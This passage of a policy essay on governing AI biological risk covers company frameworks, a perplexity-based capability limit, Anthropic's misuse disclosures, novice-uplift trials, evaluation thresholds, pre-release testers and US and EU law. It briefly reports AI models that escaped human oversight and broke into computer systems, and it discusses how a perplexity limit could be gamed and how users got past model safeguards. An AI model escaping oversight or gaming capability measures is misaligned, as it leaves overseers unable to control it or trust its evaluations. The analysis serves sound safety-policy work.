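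Under this law, company frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary, because a company that breaks the framework it filed can face a penalty. But the company still chooses the capability levels, and it can change them by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic addresses the law's definitions in separate compliance documents, so what California can enforce may differ from what the company promises in its better-known policy.

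### A limit for every company at once

If competition erodes unilateral promises, companies could make them jointly instead. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Unlike the accord, which Brockman had signed for OpenAI two months earlier, the proposal includes an event that would trigger a duty.

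Their suggested event is a score on a measure called perplexity, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text, or more exactly to each fragment of a word. Perplexity measures how surprised it is, on average, by the fragments that actually follow:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n actual fragments. If it gave three fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

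Perplexity is attractive for a system of triggers because two people with the same model and the same text will get the same number, so they need not argue over whether help for a novice was "meaningful". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing his company's figures on the measure and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. This can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models grew more capable.

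The measure is even weaker for biology, because a model's average surprise over a large body of text is almost no guide to whether it can help a novice with laboratory work. A small model trained on biological data could be dangerous even if its score on ordinary prose were unremarkable. The proposal shows that rival companies are willing to discuss shared thresholds. It also shows how a precise measure can miss the danger, as the WHO's pandemic phases did in 2009 by leaving out severity.

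### The dispute over binding rules

Panjabi objects that safeguards are voluntary and that they lack triggers. His article treats these as one complaint, but they are separate. Anthropic's level 3 was a trigger, though a voluntary one, while a law requiring annual audits would be binding but would have no trigger.

Supporters of voluntary measures can point to their speed. Anthropic and OpenAI had biological protections in force by the summer of 2025, while the Senate was still working on a federal framework in September 2026. Voluntary work can also prepare the way for law. Mowshowitz, summarising Anthropic's review of its own policy, credits the policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that California and New York then put into their laws. In the same review, Anthropic was less positive about biology, where it remained very unclear how much risk the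 models posed. Companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments quickly. Anthropic needed no one's permission to drop its pause commitment, whereas a legislature would have had to vote to remove a legal requirement.

AI companies know their models better than any official does. They see the false positives, the failed attempts at misuse and the results of tests that they can't safely publish. This is a good reason to have them help write the rules, but it doesn't mean they should make the final decision. When AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared process for setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting it, with government and civil society taking part and some means of enforcement. This arrangement would keep most of the companies' expertise.

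Flexibility is perhaps the strongest consideration for biology, where a badly drawn rule would burden vaccine research. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. WHO's experience with its pandemic phases shows the risk of fixing too much in advance. But a law can set the duty and leave the details to a body that updates them, and California's law already leaves the details to the companies. The practical choice is who may change a level and whom they have to convince.

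Competition with China is a difficulty for any American rule about AI models, including a voluntary one. Trump describes AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place", and said of cooperating with Beijing, "Why would I want to do anything?" If American rules slowed American companies but not Chinese ones, dangerous models might still appear, from developers over whom Washington has less influence. The difficulty is smaller for biological safeguards. Filters on a narrow range of biology questions do little to slow a company's work on coding or mathematics, and a check on DNA orders works the same way whichever country's model the customer used. Cooperation is also still possible, since the two governments had agreed only the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Most of the competition that Anthropic blamed for its own retreat is among American companies, and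 a federal law would bind all of those equally.

The central objection to the accord comes from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution. His *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) argues that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. "Power does not regulate itself," he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*, which also discloses that Brookings' donors include Google and Meta, both signatories of the accord. A defender of the accord could reply that outside auditors and independent directors stop a company from marking its own work, but they can do so only against a standard, and each company sets its own minimum standards, due in January 2027.

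On 16 September, thirteen days before the signing, a coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals had asked the Senate for more. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), calls for safety standards that the government sets and can enforce, and for mandatory, independent audits. It also asks Congress to treat federal rules as a floor, so that states could set stricter ones. The coalition was broader than the usual AI safety groups and included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

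The letter bases its case on that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and broke into computer systems, and on accounts from whistleblowers. It does not mention biology or specify what the standards should be. Leaving the standards open is reasonable in a letter to legislators, but deciding them is the hardest part. If the companies' own specialists can't agree on how much biological risk their models pose, a government standard could end up as vague as the voluntary ones, or precise about the wrong thing. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* offers a partial answer by limiting the law to a few major risks that people can clearly state and measure, including the misuse of AI to design biological weapons. That risk is easy enough to state, but measuring it requires evidence about what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help.

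## How much AI helps with laboratory work: disclosed cases and controlled studies

Some of the evidence on how much AI helps people with laboratory work comes from AI companies, which occasionally publish what they learn about how customers use their models. The rest comes from experiments in which some beginners get a language model and others get only the internet. Panjabi's call for triggers depends on this evidence, because he assumes that people still need materials, equipment and practical skill to act on a model's answer.

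Panjabi thinks people usually react in one of two ways when a company discloses misuse. Some are alarmed at how easy biological weapons now seem to make, while others decide that the safeguards worked and stop worrying. He would rather they asked what the AI could help that particular person do, and what it couldn't help with.

The practical barriers could weaken if models became good enough to coach a beginner through laboratory work, or if automated equipment took over the handwork, so that the beginner's skill no longer mattered. Panjabi accepts that this could happen, and two of his triggers are meant to detect it. The expert-judgment trigger concerns a non-expert who overcomes laboratory problems with AI's help. The experience trigger concerns a fall in the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

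### The five cases that Anthropic disclosed

The disclosure Panjabi cites comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases are biological. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It banned their accounts and withheld the names of their institutions and countries. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

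Of the avian influenza case, Panjabi writes, "Someone was asking an AI model how it gets crossed," where "it" is the line between a few infections and a pandemic. He describes the subject of the research fairly but leaves out who was asking and how little the model helped. The researcher worked at a credible institution and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters confined the work to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis and with devising and planning studies, and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more. The research plan was at a very early stage.

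This partly answers Panjabi's question. The model could save a trained scientist some time on desk work, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it supplied a practical skill the scientist lacked. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and although it could read the messages, it could not observe the laboratory work or see what the same person did with other companies' models.

The other cases are less reassuring about design. In one, a customer used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental plan. In two others, Anthropic's filters let most of the work through, as intended. The company had built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to judge specialists' research on substances that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic wrote that the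 help in the cases it had seen ranged from "document curation to true research assistance and acceleration".

Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A biology question from someone with a worrying affiliation is therefore weak evidence of a threat, because the combination is so common in harmless cases. Even the scientist may not know what the work is for. The company notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

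### Whether any trigger would have fired

As far as anyone can tell from Anthropic's account, none of Panjabi's triggers would have been met in these cases. The expert-judgment trigger requires a person without advanced expertise, and these were professional scientists. They also had laboratory experience or worked with people who did, so the cases can't show that AI had reduced the need for it. The remaining trigger is met when someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs one through an automated laboratory. Anthropic describes neither, but it would not normally learn of such an event, since orders go to other companies.

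Panjabi could say that this is how triggers should work. The disclosure was an alert, like the one from Cambodia, and the agreed signs were absent, so Anthropic was right to respond modestly. That argument seems right for the avian influenza case, where the model did little.

That defence is weaker for the cases in which the models did more. A trained scientist with a laboratory already has most of what a novice lacks, and anything still missing is likely to be ideas, planning or design, where models are strongest. In the summer of 2026, SecureBio's specialists tried out an OpenAI model with the company's content filters off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although a person still had to make up for its limited judgment and perspective.

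Panjabi's list therefore omits experts, whom OpenAI's framework covers at its Critical level. A comparable trigger could require action when a model greatly increases what a trained biologist can do. It would be harder to test than the triggers for novices, because experts are scarce and expensive, and the tasks they find difficult are closer to those too dangerous to use in a test. But without such a trigger, AI could help the people best placed to do harm and no action would be required.

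### A trial of novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 people could use the internet but not AI. Half of the participants studied biological subjects, so "novice" here means someone new to laboratory work who may still know biology.

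The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together stood in for a longer piece of laboratory work. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions for the tasks, so they had to find out what to do and which supplies to use. They could attempt the tasks as often as they liked. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

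Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people finished the three central tasks.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Finished the task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Finished that task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

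On the main measure the AI group did slightly worse, but there were too few successes to conclude much from the difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both a three-quarters cut in a novice's chances of success and a two-and-a-half-fold increase.

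The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were too high for each group, and both implied that AI would at least double the success rate. This is a reason to be wary of expert intuition about uplift, including when it informs official warnings.

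Because the main measure was so uninformative, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

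AI also helped people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and finished one task about six days sooner. In a longer trial, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks, or the same people might have got stuck at a slightly later step.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The low success rates are more reassuring because they occurred even without these difficulties. But most participants were students with four hours of training in using the models, and they could not study outside the sessions. A determined person with more time might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Two funders, one of them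 an association of AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

One result supports the view that the laboratory barrier was never as high as Panjabi assumes. The researchers had expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it beside an experienced colleague, but more than half of the internet group completed it without AI or a teacher. Jia and colleagues, who warned against relying on attackers' inexperience, could reasonably cite this result. The three central tasks offer their warning less support, since over 90% of both groups failed to complete them.

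### Novices at a computer

A study of computer-based work from the same month, by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Some problems were multiple-choice and others required programming, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and most did a single long task, either with or without AI.

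Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is about equal to the top of the range in the laboratory trial. The researchers also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the collections, and the novices with AI scored higher than the experts on three of them.

The comparison with experts is less controlled than the one between novices, because the experts answered under different conditions, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found some of the test questions online. But these flaws seem too small to explain a fourfold difference.

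The models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that participants were not getting the best out of the models. Some of the novices must have rejected correct answers or asked the wrong questions, so a model's own score doesn't reliably predict how well a beginner will do with it, even when all the work is on a screen. Nearly 90% of participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, though this was in 2025, before the companies tightened several of their filters.

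### How both results can be true

The two studies used many of the same models, so their results differ mostly because the tasks did. In a written test, an expert has already put the question into precise technical language. At the bench, beginners have to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and recognise a bad answer. They may spend a week on a mistaken suggestion that an expert could discard while keeping the useful ones.

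In the laboratory trial, the models gave good step-by-step guidance for some tasks but often got the specifics wrong in others. The AI group first requested supplies sooner than the internet group, and asked for the right ones about as often. Using the models more did not help on the one task with enough successes to check. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

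Some of the missing knowledge is also tacit, meaning it is hard to put into words. It includes how a healthy sample looks and how to handle it without contaminating it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single model. Video can show movements that are hard to describe in text. This gap may close as models get better at interpreting and producing visual material. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

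A project is also a chain, in which one failure can undo everything before it. Suppose that a piece of work needs ten correct judgments in a row, and that someone makes each of them correctly 58% of the time, which would be an excellent score on the hardest virology test. The chance of getting all ten right is

0.58¹⁰ ≈ 0.004

or less than half of 1%. Real work is more forgiving, because people can notice an error and try again, as the participants could. But the arithmetic shows how a model can outscore specialists one question at a time and still not get a beginner to the end.

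Written tests are still useful. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that they are the only evaluations whose results are easy to compare between companies and over time. They are also quick to run. A low score would be good evidence that a model can't replace an expert, since a model can hardly pass on answers it doesn't know. A high score shows only that the model's lack of knowledge, which is one of the obstacles, is gone.

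### Newer models and old trials

That obstacle disappeared some time ago. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 post on the Virology Capabilities Test, reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in both studies, scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's pre-release testing, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026.

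SecureBio's other results for Astra were more mixed. Astra scored 65.9% on a test about human pathogens, close to the 66.5% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of biological knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 61.6%, compared with Sol's 67.6%. It did better than Sol on longer computer tasks, such as rebuilding published biological AI models from the papers that describe them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December and the latest in the series, describes that model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biology.

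OpenAI also ran four tests of its own on GPT-6 Astra to decide whether to keep treating its models as High in biology, the level that concerns help for novices. It set an indicative threshold for each test based on how well experts do.

| What the test covers | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
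| Know-how that people usually gain by practice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because developers train models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives the highest score the model could have had. Astra passed three of the four thresholds on that basis, and two if refusals count as failures. OpenAI cautiously treated the model as High but added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion, which suggests it regards trials with real people as better evidence than its own tests.

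Trials are much slower, though. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published it in February 2026. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work, and the researchers had to add them partway through. By the time Panjabi's article appeared, the results described models more than a year old. If the trial shows that AI gives novices little practical help, it shows this only for models available in mid-2025.

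A repeat of the trial would probably show a larger benefit, but nobody can tell from written test scores whether it would be slightly or dramatically larger. The 2025 models already scored about twice as high as experts on the virology test, and novices still gained little from them in the laboratory, so another 14 points may not matter much. Other changes may matter more. Models that make fewer factual errors would remove one of the difficulties participants faced, and people have had another year to learn how to use the models.

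In November, OpenAI introduced 100 tasks that test some of what the written questions miss by having AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that tests built on charts selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work, such as failed experiments and conflicting observations. The tasks are closer to what a beginner faces, although the agents still work from files and do no physical lab work.

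Automation could make the novice trials irrelevant. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological tools across a whole project, including automated laboratory work, and that this may put biological capabilities within more people's reach. Developers have also begun to look at this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an outside evaluation by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 could carry out on its own, using harmless stand-ins. A simulation leaves out spills, faulty equipment and contaminated samples. But if machines did take over the handwork, people's lack of manual skill would no longer be a safeguard, and a trial that measures that skill would not detect the change.

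### What would count as meeting a trigger

Panjabi's wording allows opposite readings of the same evidence. His expert-judgment trigger needs evidence that "someone" without advanced expertise used AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgment. Zhang and colleagues arguably provided it eight months before he wrote, since their novices beat experts at answering questions about laboratory problems. But if the person has to overcome the problem in a real laboratory, nobody has yet shown that this has happened. In the laboratory trial, four people in the AI group finished the central tasks, but so did five people without AI.

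A single success story could not show that AI made the difference, because some beginners succeed without it, so the trigger needs a comparison group. A workable version might fire when, in a controlled trial, novices with AI complete practical tasks significantly more often than novices without it, who rarely complete them. The agreement would also have to state how large the difference must be.

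Such a trial would have to be large. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the standard 5% level, is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. If AI doubled the 6.6% success rate of the internet group to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They could manage with fewer by choosing somewhat easier tasks, or by counting intermediate steps as they did in 2025, but then critics could say that the tasks no longer required an expert.

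The experience trigger is further from being measurable. Panjabi asks for "proof" that AI has "substantially reduced" the experience that dangerous work requires. To measure this, researchers would have to compare beginners who use AI with people who don't use it but have, say, six months or two years of practice. If the beginners did as well as the people with two years of practice, AI would have replaced about two years of experience on those tasks. The trial by Hong and colleagues had no experienced group, so it can't provide that figure. No responsible researcher would use dangerous work as a test, so the proof would always rest on harmless substitutes, and someone would have to decide in advance that a result on them is good enough.

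Nobody has agreed on a cut-off for either trigger, partly because of the nature of biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that a model that can find and exploit a software weakness can do damage immediately, while in biology someone must still do physical work. Dangerous biological capability will therefore probably emerge "along a spectrum of uplift" rather than at a single clear line. Any cut-off on that spectrum is partly a choice about how much risk to accept. Hong and colleagues also note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice.

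Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High level because models may now score too close to the maximum for the results to mean much. It has already replaced two of its tests for the Critical level, and says that setting a threshold is difficult for most of the new ones. It chose provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra passed none of them. An international agreement that named a particular test and score in 2025 might well be obsolete by now.

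The choice of baseline can also hide a change. Testers usually compare a new model with the previous one, as SecureBio did when it found no distinct step up in GPT-6.2 Astra. If each model is slightly more helpful than the last, no single release will seem to call for action, however large the total change becomes. A trigger would need a fixed baseline like the one Hong and colleagues used when they compared AI with the internet alone. That baseline is becoming artificial, and they had to block AI-generated summaries in search engines to maintain it.

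As with briefing the President and ordering vaccines, each action also needs its own cut-off. If the uncertainty around the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4-fold follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published range well, there was about a 13% chance that the models of mid-2025 at least doubled a novice's success on a typical task. Suppose that a government wants to guard against a doubling. By the rule p > F / (F + M), a 13% chance is enough to justify any measure for which a missed danger would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, since the cut-off is then 9%. It is too low to justify a measure so burdensome that the two errors would be equally bad, since the cut-off is then 50%.

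## Independent testing before a model is released

Panjabi pairs his expert-judgment trigger with independent evaluators who red-team models before deployment. He contrasts this with "voluntary company disclosures" but says little more about it. Taken literally, the proposal has the steps in the wrong order, because evidence of what someone did with a model usually arrives after its release, too late for pre-release testing. The pairing works if the evaluators produce the evidence themselves by watching novices use an unreleased model, or if all developers must submit their next models for testing once there is such evidence about one model. Both versions need testers whom the developers don't control.

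### What makes a tester independent

Testers can look for abilities that a developer would rather not find if they choose their own tests, and they can report bad results without losing a customer if they don't depend on the developer for income. They need access to the model without its filters to tell whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or a filter is blocking its answers. Their independence also depends on who sees the results and who can delay a release because of them.

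In the United States and Britain, developers decide how much access testers get, and no tester has the power to delay a release. The arrangements differ on the other points.

| | Auditor under the accord | US government centre | UK AI Security Institute | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The auditor, working from the company's own standards | The centre | The institute | The evaluator, within its agreement with the developer |
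| Who pays | The company | US taxpayers | UK taxpayers | Often the developer or donors |
| Who sees the results | The company and a committee of its board | The developer and the government | The developer and the government, and sometimes the public | The developer, and sometimes the public |

### Who tests models now

The US centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). No statute establishes the centre, but a bill described by ArcaMax would do so and require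 the Commerce Department to appoint a director. The centre's standards would still be voluntary.

CAISSI is poorly equipped for the job Panjabi has in mind. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

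The centre's independence from the White House is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says three senior CAISSI officials are to report to two presidential advisers. One of the advisers, Michael Kratsios, had argued at the UN against a pause in AI development. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, found critics who worry that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, and others who think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

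The federal government's formal process for pre-release testing does not cover biology. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finalised the voluntary framework by early August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House did not publish it.

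This is close to a trigger, but the benchmark is classified and the action is optional, so outsiders can't tell whether a model reached the benchmark or whether its developer then cooperated.

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could shut a model down without any such process. Five Democratic senators describe the episode in a letter included in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing an undisclosed security concern, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later, after private negotiations. The security concern later turned out to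 be a narrow finding about a jailbreak.

The government had not announced in advance what would trigger such an action. The senators accepted that the concern may have been real, but asked what standards the government had applied, how a company could appeal, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science department, has more money than the US centre but no more legal power over a release. In November 2024 the two published the results of a joint pre-release test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biological abilities, and it showed that two governments can examine an unreleased model together and publish their conclusions, with the developer's consent.

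Private evaluators such as SecureBio do much of the specialised work, and SecureBio publishes its own reports. Other people can then use the findings, and they sometimes overstate them. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, link to SecureBio's report on GPT-6 Astra to support their claim that models can outperform experts at laboratory troubleshooting. They specify that they mean in evaluations, but a hurried reader could easily take the claim as a finding about real laboratories.

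CAISSI also relies on private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale AI, which published the test, also helped run the computer-based study of novices. Meta, which develops frontier models and signed the accord, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A tester's independence depends on its owners as much as its customers, though Meta's stake doesn't make DualChem a bad test.

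### Auditing controls and measuring abilities

An external auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work, while a tester in Panjabi's sense measures what a model enables people to do. Both matter, because the expected amount of dangerous help from a model depends on the two together:

dangerous help = dangerous requests × share that get past the safeguards × share of those answers that make a real difference

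If a model receives 1,000 dangerous requests, 1% get past its safeguards, and 2% of the resulting answers make a real difference, the expected number of harmful answers is 0.2. If a more capable model raises that 2% to 10%, the expected number rises to 1. An auditor who looked only at the safeguards would report the same 1% in both cases.

A tester can miss problems that an auditor would catch. Measuring Claude's knowledge of biology could not have revealed the lapse in Anthropic's classifiers for contractors, but an auditor who compared the company's written policy with its systems probably would have found it.

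Some proposals in Congress for outside scrutiny are closer to an audit than to a test of the model. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, defines an assessment as a licensed outside body's review of a developer's safety framework and governance. Such a review could show that a company follows its own rules on biological risk. It would not by itself produce the evidence that Panjabi's trigger requires, which has to come from people trying to carry out tasks with the model.

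### The AI Safety Board bill

On 29 September 2026, the day of the signing at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions. An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

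Brian Schatz of Hawaii co-sponsored Warner's bill. He doubted that companies heading for the largest initial public offerings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim of New Jersey also spoke in support of the bill.

Warner called the September bill "as pared down as possible", and it seems narrower than his July bill. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* that the July bill would make government testing of the most advanced models mandatory. The September bill guaranteed the access testers need, but not testing itself. The standards the board set would have determined whether it could hold back a dangerous model after the 45 days.

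Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the committee that handles commerce legislation, objected. He said he shared the safety concerns, but that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, cited the race with China, and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

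Cruz's worry about the Commerce Department deserves to be taken seriously, because in June the department had Anthropic's models taken offline within hours without disclosing its reasons. But the department already has that power, so blocking the bill didn't protect any company from it. A law could require published standards and let companies appeal to a judge, which would answer this part of his objection while keeping the 45 days. His complaint about haste is also fair, since unanimous consent skips the usual debate and amendments. We can't infer much from the bill's failure about how many senators would have voted for it.

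Two days later Warner said he would keep pushing his bill, but that he expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Cruz has been negotiating a separate bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress. If Warner's bill doesn't pass by early January, when this Congress ends, someone will have to introduce it again.

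Mandatory testing has support in both parties. The Republican Josh Hawley wants it for national security reasons, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued against burdensome rules.

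### What current law requires

No American law in force in early December 2026 requires an outsider to test a frontier model for biological risk before release. California requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside tester. The European Union comes closest to requiring such testing, through a voluntary code.

| Law or code | Status in early December 2026 | Outside testing for biological risk |
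|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Not required. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required. The duties are mainly to publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Testing required for the most capable models, but the developer may do it |
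| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary to sign | Required of signatories, with exceptions |

A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply with California's law by disclosing that it used none. That disclosure would be useful to the public, but Panjabi considers disclosure by companies inadequate.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for these risks, which include help with biological weapons. They may skip this if the new model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they made a proper search and found no qualified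 evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it. This gives a body outside the company a legal way to stop a model in Europe, although the Act does not require developers to get official approval before release.

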